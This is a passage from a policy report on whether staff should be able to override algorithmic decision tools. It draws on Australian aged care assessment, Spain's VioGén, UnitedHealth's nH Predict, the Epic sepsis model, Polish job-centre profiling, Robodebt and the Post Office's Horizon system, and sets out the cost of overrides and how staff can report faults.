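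The department's reasons were legal as well as practical. Two weeks before the launch, Blackwood (2025), in *Dot points on override*, explained to a colleague that delegates must set funding levels by the criteria in the government's rules. According to the talking points that the department released with her email, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules allows no ongoing level other than the software's result. Scarr (2026), a member of the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, disputed this in *Senate Speech*, objecting that the section does not mention overrides and that nobody had told the committee of a ban. But rules that fix the criteria for each level can exclude other levels without mentioning overrides, and the Ombudsman later agreed that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result.

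The law and the manual therefore impose the restriction, but the software does not enforce it. An assessor can still select a different ongoing level, although My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* prohibits her from doing so and the delegate from approving it. Restoring the power would require a change in the law but little programming.

With the result fixed, the delegate's main task on home-support levels is to check that the assessor filled in the tool properly and return the form for amendment if it contains a mistake. When Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for, officials told the inquiry that assessors were there to run the tool. Assessors keep some say over the support plan and certain services, within the limits of the result. This arrangement makes sense if every wrong result comes from a wrong entry, but if the entries are accurate and the result is still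 unsuitable, neither the assessor nor the delegate can correct it. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, accused the department of missing the point by blaming assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

The department allows one departure from strict consistency. If a reassessment produces a lower level than a client already has, the assessor must recommend the existing level. Two people with identical answers can then receive different funding because one joined earlier. The department has good reasons to spare people a cut, and the exception shows that it will accept some inconsistency to avoid a harm it considers serious enough.

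Sweden's Public Employment Service also limits how far caseworkers may deviate from its assessment tool, which uses recorded data to estimate how close a jobseeker is to finding work. The estimate helps determine what support the person gets. If a caseworker learns that a jobseeker is about to lose his childcare, she has evidence that the estimate is wrong. In Australia, by contrast, the rules define the correct level as the one that follows from the answers, so a result can be legally correct but clinically wrong. An assessor with equally strong evidence would therefore need a power to depart from the rule itself. A wrong result may also be easier to correct in Sweden, since the service can reassess a jobseeker later, whereas an old person who falls while waiting for care may never recover.

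### What the Australian review figures show

Applicants who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By early June 2026 they had made 989 requests, and the department had closed 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing, according to Aged Care Guide. That leaves 65 closed requests unexplained.

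Requests rose steeply. The opposition MP Batt points out in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that the previous assessment system drew only 170 in all of 2024–25. He spreads the 989 requests over five months, but even over seven months the monthly rate is about ten times higher than before. The increase is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it is weaker evidence about how often the tool is wrong, because publicity and the new law may also have led more people to ask.

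Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. As with American insurance appeals, that figure leaves out everyone who never asked for a review, so it is not the tool's error rate. If the tool had produced 100,000 results by then, the review figures would be consistent with anywhere from 132 to 59,000 errors.

Even among the 224, a decision may have changed because the assessor entered something wrongly or the applicant sent in new medical evidence, rather than because the algorithm failed. An affirmed decision can still contain an error if the reviewer had to apply the same criteria. The 215 withdrawals are also ambiguous, since some applicants may have given up while others may have obtained a new assessment.

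Other counts have similar problems. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Such examples can show that a type of error exists but not how common it is, and providers have an interest in higher funding. The Ombudsman did not measure an error rate either. He examined how the department ran the system but did not determine whether the algorithm's clinical results were right.

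### Attempts to restore the override in Australia

In June 2026 the department introduced an escalation path for disputed results, which Liao also described. Assessors could amend the entries behind a result but still could not change the result itself. HelloCare dismissed this as a modest administrative fix. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, said the finished system betrayed what the group had intended. The government was also conducting a rapid review of how the tool set priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review left out human oversight.

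The opposition, the Greens and Pocock then brought a bill to let qualified assessors overturn a result. The Senate passed it at the start of July, but the governing Labor party voted against it and had enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. On 2 July, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism instead. Under a procedure announced that month, assessors could refer results to the department if they thought them wrong.

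The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the public could not tell how answers became results. The department had released information about the algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department defended itself by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

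He also said the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created, according to remarks quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. In the part of the process that people still controlled, he found that the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's coverage. This finding undermines the claim that the software receives reliable answers, but an unqualified assessor is also a poor person to trust with an override.

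Anderson recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. He doubted that July's referral procedure was enough. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. Ten days earlier, the government had announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

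In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians intervene at the point of assessment. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee also worried that a new priority mechanism for people with complex needs was too inflexible at that stage. Ministers had still not accepted a general override, and the Senate's bill had not become law.

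The government's exceptional-circumstances route would work well if unsuitable results were rare. But even if only 5% of results were unsuitable, 100,000 assessments would produce 5,000 of them, too many for a route designed for exceptions. Nobody has published the actual rate, so the government is deciding how broad the remedy should be before it knows how many results are unsuitable.

### One-way overrides and police protection in Spain

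The Australian bill proposed a one-way override, which was narrower than much of the debate about it. It would have let assessors overturn a result only if the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, so they could not have changed results that were too generous.

VioGén, the Spanish police system for cases of violence by a partner or former partner, is the best-known example of this form. Officers answer questions about the victim, the aggressor and the violence, and the software produces a risk level that determines the protection police offer. In the version police used before the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2 in 2025, officers could raise the level but not lower it. An officer who wrongly raises a level uses police time on a woman who needed less protection, but a woman whose level is wrongly lowered may die. A one-way power prevents officers from wrongly lowering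 a level while still letting them use what they learn from an interview.

The power to raise a score helps only when the officer disagrees with the software. An officer who accepts a low score out of automation bias will not raise it. If the police have a fixed number of patrols, unnecessary increases can also reduce the protection other people receive. Regular reassessment can bring inflated scores back down, provided the software responds to the new facts.

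In home care, a raise-only rule has a more predictable cost. Assessors correct some of the results that are too low and none that are too high, so spending rises even if every override is right. An authority can limit the added spending by letting assessors raise a result one level on their own and requiring approval for anything higher. It could also set aside a fixed sum for overrides, but once that sum runs out, applicants will get less than identical applicants got earlier, which defeats some of the purpose of a consistent tool.

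### Requiring approval or allowing free overrides

When changes need approval, a second person filters them, which can matter a great deal if staff fix about as many errors as they introduce. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, staff fixed 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and spoiled 19 correct results, a net gain of one. If a supervisor accepts 90% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones, 18 errors are fixed and about eight correct results are spoiled, so the net gain rises to about ten. If the supervisor can't tell good proposals from bad and accepts half of each, the net gain falls to half an error, and the supervisor still has to read all 39 proposals.

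So a supervisor's approval is worthwhile only if the supervisor has information that the software lacks. A colleague who can telephone the applicant, or who knows the local hospital's discharge habits, may judge the case well. An official in the capital who sees only the form has the same information as the software. Referring Australian cases to the department has this weakness, unless the assessor can send an account of what she saw and the reviewer gives it weight.

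Requiring approval can also harm people by delaying their help. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, one family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite high needs. An approval process that took another two months would prolong that wait. The agency can reduce the harm by setting a short deadline for approval and letting the proposed result apply until the supervisor decides. But applying the result early is practical only when the agency can later withdraw the help without much damage.

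Free overrides avoid the delay and let staff act on facts that nobody foresaw. They are easier to justify for staff who have new information about each case and discuss it with colleagues, as the American child-protection teams do, than for people who work alone and never learn how their decisions turned out.

### Changing the entries instead of the result

Agencies that refuse overrides often point out that staff can correct the form. Corrections are essential for real mistakes, such as the misleading tick about washing and dressing. In Australia, a delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the original decision.

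But the form doesn't cover every need. Suppose the applicant's husband lifts her in and out of bed and is about to have back surgery. If the form doesn't ask about changes in a carer's health, every answer can be accurate and seven hours will still be too few. With an override, the assessor can enter fourteen hours and write down the reason. If she can edit only the entries, she must either leave the couple without enough help or invent a condition, such as incontinence, that she expects to raise the score.

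Letting staff edit entries thus tempts conscientious assessors to falsify records. The Australian tool requires an assessor to confirm on every page that she has reviewed the information and that it is correct, so if she invented a condition, she would be making a false statement. The invented condition may also mislead the nurse who later plans the woman's care. And an assessor who refuses to lie gets less for her clients than a colleague who lies, which brings back the unequal treatment that the ban on overrides was supposed to prevent.

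The damage to the rule itself can last longer. Suppose the tool gives seven hours to 1,000 applicants who need fourteen because their carers will soon be unable to help. If assessors override 600 of the results, the people who maintain the rule will see 600 changes made for much the same reason. They can then add a question about carers, which will help the other 400 when their cases come up again. If assessors instead falsely record incontinence for the 600, the log will contain no disagreements. It will show 600 incontinent people receiving fourteen hours and 400 others receiving seven, so the rule will appear to be working well. If the agency uses its records to revise the algorithm, as the Australian department did with its 2024–25 assessments, the false entries will distort the next version too.

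The Australian software makes such editing harder because it shows the result only after the assessor has finalised the form, which she can then amend only if the delegate sends it back. Experienced assessors may still learn which answers affect the result, and publishing the rules makes this easier. But applicants and outside experts need the rules to find mistakes, so keeping them secret would be a poor solution. A better safeguard is to keep the original entry alongside any amendment, with the evidence for the change. The agency can then look for offices where amendments repeatedly move scores just over a threshold.

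It can also let staff record a disagreement without acting on it. Even where the law binds the assessor to seven hours, she could enter the hours she thinks right and her reason. The entry would not change the award or add to spending, but it would show the people who maintain the rule where it fails. It would also help an applicant who asked for a review, because the reviewer would have more than the form to go on.

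### Matching the power to the decision

An agency can choose a form of override based on how much harm a wrong result does, what information staff have that the system lacks, and whether the agency can undo the mistake. The table gives a starting point for common combinations.

| Harm from a wrong result | What staff know beyond the entries | Can the agency undo it? | Suitable power |
|---|---|---|---|
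| Modest | Nothing relevant | Yes, for example by back payment | No override; staff correct entries and report suspected faults |
| Modest | A few well-understood exceptions | Yes | Listed grounds, with approval for cases the list omits |
| Modest | Much that is relevant, with feedback on how past decisions turned out | Yes | Free, with a recorded reason |
| Severe in one direction | Relevant facts about the person | Not in that direction | Free towards the safer result; approval for the opposite change |
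| Severe in both directions | Relevant facts about the person | Only partly | Approval by somebody who can examine those facts, with a short deadline |
| Severe | Nothing relevant | No | No override, but power to hold the case for expert review |

The agency should adjust the choice once it has estimates of h and f. If an audit shows that staff who know a lot still spoil more results than they fix, the agency should require approval or narrow the grounds for changes, unless the errors staff fix are much more harmful than the ones they introduce. The agency may also need to give staff different powers over different results within one system. An assessor may know a lot about an applicant's daily needs but very little about how urgent the case is compared with thousands of others, so the assessor could have more freedom to change the hours of care than the applicant's place in the queue.

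Home care for an elderly person belongs in the fourth row. Too little help can lead to a fall, and later payments cannot undo the injury, while the authority can reduce an over-generous award at the next assessment. The assessor has also seen how the person lives. She should therefore be able to raise the hours immediately, up to a set limit. She should need a colleague's agreement to exceed that limit or to lower the hours. The department's concern for consistency is a good reason to set the limit and audit how assessors use it, but not to ban every change.

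## Setting what an override costs the staff member

An assessor who may raise an applicant's hours on her own authority still has to find time to do it, and she may have to defend the change afterwards. If accepting the software's figure takes one click, staff will skip many justified overrides. In the catch-rate formula, this effort and risk lower the chance of acting. Suppose staff notice 200 of 400 errors and may change all of them, but the effort or risk deters them nine times in ten. They catch 20 errors, fewer than the 42 in the earlier example, where they were allowed to change only 30% of the errors they noticed.

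An organisation can unintentionally make overrides burdensome for staff, because separate teams design the form, set the performance targets and write the rules on sign-off.

### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action officials should consider next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

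Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents on the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. It argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting, especially when they have targets and a backlog. It also says the Home Office has listed people under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. Officials who open the file may spot such an error, but they then have to write an explanation, which they would not have to do if they clicked "accept".

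The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not start the recommended action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. Accepting may therefore lead to more work later, which Privacy International's comparison leaves out. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the commissioner accepted the Home Office's account, but was ruling on whether the department could withhold documents and did not test how officials behave.

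Privacy International's evidence is similarly limited. It shows that rejecting a recommendation takes an extra step, but not how many bad recommendations officials accepted to avoid that step. In August 2025 the group made a second complaint to the ICO, this time under data-protection law. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance leave so little human scrutiny that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. The group still listed no outcome in May 2026.

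### Targets tied to the system's output

A performance target can penalize staff for overrides even when the software lets them override easily. The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays an investigation by the health-news outlet STAT, which reported that managers told clinical employees to aim to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected days.

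For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who added a single day would miss it. If it applied to her average, 50 such patients would give her ten days' leeway over 1,000 projected days. She could give ten patients an extra day each, but after that she would have to shorten another stay for every day she added. In both versions, a justified extension counts against her as much as an unjustified one.

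UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, which developed the tool through naviHealth, denies using it to decide coverage. A spokesperson said the tool helps providers and families understand what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Even if that is right, employees may feel bound by a guide when managers measure them against it, so the denial doesn't settle whether the goal existed or what effect it had.

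The courts have not settled it either. The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025 the court dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, as Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents requested in six of the plaintiffs' seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

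The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence so late (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The documents may eventually show whether managers set the goal and whether it changed any patient's care.

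### Asking a second person

Nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California cannot question the results of the Epic Sepsis Model without a doctor's approval, according to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse who thinks an alarm is false has to find, interrupt and persuade a doctor, but she can follow the alarm without asking anyone.

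False alarms make this rule more burdensome for staff, and there are doubts about the model's accuracy. Healthcare Brew cites 2021 research that found its predictions "substantially worse" than its developer had reported. Scientific American also describes the model as less accurate than marketed. It includes Epic's reply that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and notes that the company has since released a version it claims performs better.

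There is still a good argument for requiring approval here, because sepsis can kill quickly and wrongly dismissing an alarm may do far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. But this argument applies only to dismissing alarms. A nurse who suspects sepsis in a patient the model has not flagged should be able to call for treatment without first getting approval to override the model.

National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024 to find out how common such limits are. Healthcare Brew reports that 40% could not override algorithms' predictions about patient outcomes and that 29% could not change software-generated data on wounds or pain. The union's *Risky Business* describes the 29% more broadly, as nurses who could not override the software when they disagreed with its determinations. According to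 Advisory Board (2024), half of the nurses said their employers used algorithms to assess how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of those, 69% said their own assessments differed from the software's.

These figures come from union members, and National Nurses United used them to call for an immediate pause on new AI in health care. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some who said they could not override may have had permission that nobody had told them about, in which case they need training rather than a new rule. The survey also cannot show whether the nurse's judgment or the software's output was correct when the two differed.

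An American Nurses Foundation survey from March 2024 had more favourable results. McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* reports that between 63% and 70% of nurses rated each of eight uses of AI very helpful. Nurses most often called diagnosis and clinical decision support, the category closest to sepsis alerts, very risky (38%). The two surveys asked different questions, so both could be accurate. The union's survey is good evidence that many nurses feel unable to override, but it doesn't establish what share of American nurses feel this way.

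### Time pressure and blame in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. The software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, and the total decided the profile. A third of unemployed people ended up in profile III, according to the German research institute HIIG. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to get this profile, which made them less likely to get help.

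Clerks could change a profile but reportedly did so in only about 0.6% of cases, held back by time pressure and fear of blame. If that figure is right and the software misclassified 5% of people, clerks corrected at most 12% of its errors. The software may have been wrong less often, but in a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

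A clerk in that position would have reason to fear blame. If she accepts a wrong profile, she can say that she followed the ministry's software. If she changes the profile and the jobseeker then drops out of an expensive training course, her supervisor may ask why she intervened. She runs that risk even if she is right more often than the software. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the Polish tool, describes it as "supposedly neutral and purely technical". A clerk who contradicts a tool with that reputation can easily appear to be doing someone a favour.

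The risk of blame also adds to the time an override takes. If one override in 20 leads to a two-hour inquiry, inquiries add an average of six minutes per override, on top of the time spent on the form. Staff may give the inquiry more weight than that, because it is unpleasant and could affect a promotion.

### Why some friction is useful

Making overrides effortless would also create problems. The inspector general who oversees US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was concerned that the agency might release people who posed a risk to public safety. According to HSToday, the inspector general recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their decisions, especially when they override the agency's risk tool. ICE agreed. Without a written reason, a reviewer cannot tell whether the officer had information that was missing from the tool or was guessing.

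The reasons staff give for overrides also help the people who maintain the software. In the earlier home-care example, a log of 600 changes from seven hours to fourteen, without reasons, would have let maintainers see that there was a problem, but not that the form needed a question about carers' health.

Friction can also discourage staff from acting on weak hunches. Suppose a caseworker would give up v minutes of her time to correct a wrong result, and thinks spoiling a correct result is equally bad. Let p be her confidence that the result is wrong and c the extra minutes that an override takes. She will override if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

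p·v − (1 − p)·v > c

Rearranging this gives the confidence she needs:

p > 1/2 + c/(2v)

If v is 20 minutes and overriding takes no extra time, she overrides whenever she thinks the result is more likely wrong than right. If overriding takes one extra minute, she needs to be 52.5% sure the result is wrong. If it takes 14, she needs to be 85% sure, so she leaves alone a result she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. Once the extra time reaches 20 minutes, she never overrides, however sure she is.

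A higher threshold for overriding helps if it prevents more bad overrides than good ones. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, staff fixed 20 results per 1,000 and spoiled 19. If extra effort prevents half of the bad overrides and a quarter of the good ones, the net gain rises from 1 to 5.5 results per 1,000. If it prevents half of each, the net gain falls to 0.5. Requiring extra effort is therefore useful only if staff tend to be more confident in their good overrides than in their bad ones.

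Making overrides take longer is a poor defence against favouritism. A caseworker who wants to help her cousin will gladly spend fifteen minutes on a form, while a colleague who has a long queue and is handling a stranger's file may not. Requiring staff to give a reason that somebody else may check is a better deterrent, and writing the reason can be quick.

### What ten overrides a week cost

A hypothetical caseworker has 12 minutes for each case, so she handles 180 cases in 36 hours of casework. She spends 11 minutes reading the file and checking the result, and one minute accepting it. An override takes her 15 minutes instead of one, because she has to write a statement and attach documents, so the whole case takes 26 minutes.

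If she makes ten justified overrides in a week, they take 140 extra minutes, the time she would spend on nearly 12 cases. To finish all 180 cases, she can work those minutes as overtime or take about 49 seconds from each of the other 170. If she takes the time from the other cases, she has less of it to check their results and is more likely to miss errors in them.

Suppose the agency replaces the statement with a two-minute entry, consisting of a reason code and a sentence of explanation. It also picks one override in five at random for review, and she spends a further 13 minutes writing a full account of each. Ten overrides then take ten extra minutes for the entries and 26 for the two full accounts.

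| Arrangement | Extra time for ten overrides | How far she falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute statement every time | 140 minutes | 11.7 cases |
| Two-minute entry, no review | 10 minutes | 0.8 cases |
| Two-minute entry, full account for one in five | 36 minutes | 3 cases |
| The same, with the time credited to her | 36 minutes | None |

With review, the average override takes 3.6 extra minutes, so a caseworker who values a correction at 20 minutes needs to be 59% sure instead of 85%. The agency spends 1.7% of her casework time on ten corrections, which is probably much less than it would spend on the appeals. Its reviewers also save time, because they read two full accounts a week instead of ten.

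Sampling makes it easier to get away with a single corrupt override, which has an 80% chance of escaping review. But someone who makes ten has only about an 11% chance that all of them escape. The agency can also review every unusually large change and sample the rest.

### Rules for setting the cost

**Accepting and rejecting should take similar effort.** Making rejecting easier is usually better than making accepting harder. An extra minute on each of the caseworker's 170 acceptances would add 170 minutes a week, more than her ten overrides took under the old form. The agency could instead ask for a two-minute reason for one acceptance in 20, which would add about 17 minutes. Staff should also have as long to undo an acceptance as a rejection. This rule is based on judgement. The IPIC documents show that unequal effort exists in practice, but they do not measure its effect.

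**Staff should give a reason code and a short explanation in their own words.** Codes let the agency count how often the same problem occurs, and the explanation covers problems the codes leave out. The Polish interview shows the risk of relying on codes alone. HIIG says its questions seemed open but had fixed answers, including 22 for a person's main obstacle to finding work. Someone whose obstacle wasn't listed had to pick the nearest one. This recommendation is also a judgement, although the inspector general's advice to ICE supports written reasons.

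**The agency should credit the time an override takes.** Otherwise, the staff who correct the most errors will appear slowest. The credit should match the time staff need, because a 15-minute credit for a two-minute entry would reward needless overrides. The arithmetic supports this rule, but how strongly staff would respond to the credit is a matter of judgement.

**No one should have an individual target for agreeing with the system.** This rule has the most evidence behind it. In the bail studies by Angelova and colleagues, override rates did not distinguish good judges from bad ones, and election pressure made judges follow detention recommendations more often without noticeably better results. A target for agreement could fail in the same ways, though applying findings from bail courts to insurers or job centres takes some judgement. A minimum number of overrides would be just as bad,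 because staff could meet it by changing correct results. Managers can judge individuals by reviewing their decisions, and use override rates to look for problems across an office, though a low rate has several possible causes.

**Staff should need approval only for overrides that could do serious harm.** For example, a nurse should need approval to dismiss a sepsis alarm, but not to add a few hours to someone's care. When staff need approval, someone authorised to give it should be available at the time. This rule is mostly judgement, though the earlier calculation about supervisors' approval supports it.

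Reviewers should examine acceptances as well as overrides. If they examine only overrides, a cautious clerk can avoid scrutiny by always agreeing with the software. Managers should also tell staff that they will not punish an honest, reasoned override that turns out to be wrong, whatever protection the law provides. This too is a judgement, because the reports from Poland suggest why it matters but are too thin to prove it.

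An agency can replace some of these judgements with evidence by introducing the two-minute entry in a randomly chosen half of its offices and auditing a sample of decisions in all of them. Suppose that, at a 5% error rate, the share of wrong results that staff correct rises from 40% to 50%, and the share of correct results that they wrongly change rises from 2% to 2.3%. The net reduction in errors would then grow from 1 to about 3 per 1,000 decisions. If the share of correct results that they wrongly change rises to 3% instead, overrides would add a net 3.5 errors per 1,000 decisions, and the agency would need to make overriding somewhat harder again.

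## Building a channel for staff to report system faults

Even if an agency makes overrides easy, the next applicant will get the same wrong result until somebody changes the rule. Front-line staff are usually in the best position to tell the people who can change it. But reporting a fault is not always enough. People who worked with Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon system complained early, yet the faults went on harming people for years.

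### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with the income the person had declared. For example, a claimant might have no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully declare no income and collect a benefit, then earn A$26,000 from a job over the other 13. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit, although she owed nothing.

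Officials used to treat such a mismatch as a reason to open the file. According to barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog, compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year before Robodebt, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer who found the start date of the claimant's job would have seen that there was no debt. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to prove that the averaged figure was wrong.

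Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland for the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk about the averaged figures. "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," she wrote, calling this a fraudulent act. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her messages from the report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme.

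Her warning came months before the department launched the scheme's online platform in September 2016. A manager could easily have tested it by comparing fifty averaged debts with the payslips on file. But a supervisor normally deals with how an officer handles her files, and a help desk explains the procedure. Neither is likely to have the power to change the procedure or a duty to find out whether it is lawful.

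Other warnings failed too. While Robodebt was still a proposal, an official named Kimber wrote in a draft email that existing policy and legislation did not support it, but later edits softened the wording, as The Mandarin also recounts. In December 2016 the tax office wrote to the department with concerns about the department's use of tax data. In 2018 the department's own Secretary raised the scheme's lawfulness with its chief counsel, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026).

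Taylor retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded, The Canberra Times reports. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and it later reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A$2,000 each. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises the commission's findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

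The commission recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, consult front-line staff properly when it designs programmes and give them better ways to report problems. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. In 2016, Taylor needed a recipient who was required to check her claim and tell her the result. A new address for feedback would not have been enough, because she already had two places to write to.

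### Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches under contract. From about 1999 they did their accounts on Horizon, software that Fujitsu supplied. Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and entered the totals, which Horizon compared with its own records. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) describes what happened when the two didn't match. The sub-postmaster had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 from his own pocket. He could pay a larger shortfall at once or "settle centrally", which in practice meant asking for time to pay. He could not open the branch for the next period until he had completed the accounts using Horizon's figures.

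Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had no screen where a sub-postmaster could report that a figure was wrong. Its chief architect told the court that the designers had left out a "dispute" button on purpose. A sub-postmaster could telephone a helpline, but Horizon did not record the dispute. The accounts therefore looked as though he had accepted the shortfall, and the Post Office argued in court that they were binding for that reason. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, had rejected this argument in an earlier judgment.

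Sub-postmasters could rarely find the cause themselves. They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on till rolls. Only Fujitsu's audit data showed which keys somebody had pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu and pay a fee for requests beyond a yearly allowance. Some Post Office documents suggest that the fee may have discouraged it from asking.

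Fujitsu's engineers knew about many of the bugs. In February 2006 one wrote that a problem "has been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. But Fraser found that Fujitsu routinely noted known bugs in its files without telling the sub-postmaster concerned. Its staff sometimes ruled out user error and then closed the record with a misleading code. Fujitsu also kept no central count of the bugs that came to light through sub-postmasters' complaints, so years later the court's experts could not use one to work out how often Horizon had caused a shortfall.

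Comparing helpline calls could have exposed a fault even if most sub-postmasters never rang. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bug hits 30 branches in a month and six of them call the helpline. If the helpline normally gets one call every few months about that type of transaction, six in a month is an obvious warning to anybody who sorts the calls by transaction. But if six different people answer the calls and nobody compares them, each hears about only one branch with money missing.

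Alan Bates, who later led the sub-postmasters' lawsuit, had a shortfall of £1,041. He wrote to the people he understood to be handling it and got no acknowledgement. The Post Office eventually wrote off the sum without explaining how it had arisen, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*. Bates was spared the money, but the write-off, like an override that nobody reports, did nothing to help the next branch with an unexplained shortfall.

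The Post Office also dismissed complaints from people it had good reason to believe. One was Latif, a sub-postmaster it had trusted to train others. He testified that he had followed the usual steps to move £2,000 between two terminals and that the money had vanished from Horizon. The Post Office answered that this could not have happened if he had followed the steps. Fraser believed Latif, whose experience closely resembled a known bug. The Post Office's records of disputed corrections to branch accounts were incomplete, but its figures for corrections involving the bank Santander implied that 23% of the disputed ones had been wrong.

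Even a request from the chief executive could fail to get a fault investigated. On 1 July 2016 Paula Vennells, then chief executive of the Post Office, asked for a point-by-point answer to a blog about a Horizon error. A colleague called for an urgent review but told the same people to stand down later that day. The court received heavily redacted emails, so the reason is unknown, but Mr Justice Fraser could think of no justifiable one.

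Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) confirms that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened, and that sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The Post Office went on using Horizon's data to prosecute people until 2013. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted many hundreds, and the Post Office held many thousands liable for losses that did not exist. By the end of September 2026, redress schemes had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

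Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report is mainly about the harm and the compensation. The chair has left the evidence on who knew what for later volumes. According to the inquiry, he was still waiting in November 2026 for the people he criticises to respond. Those volumes may further explain why the complaints achieved nothing. Fraser's judgment already shows that sub-postmasters could not log a dispute on the system and that nobody kept reliable figures on what their complaints had uncovered.

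### Why staff stay silent or work around a fault

Taylor and the sub-postmasters at least spoke up. Morrison and Milliken, in *Organizational Silence* (2000), argue that staff keep problems to themselves when they share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. They think this belief spreads where managers dislike bad news and assume they know best. Their paper is theoretical, so it explains how silence could take hold but does not measure how common it is.

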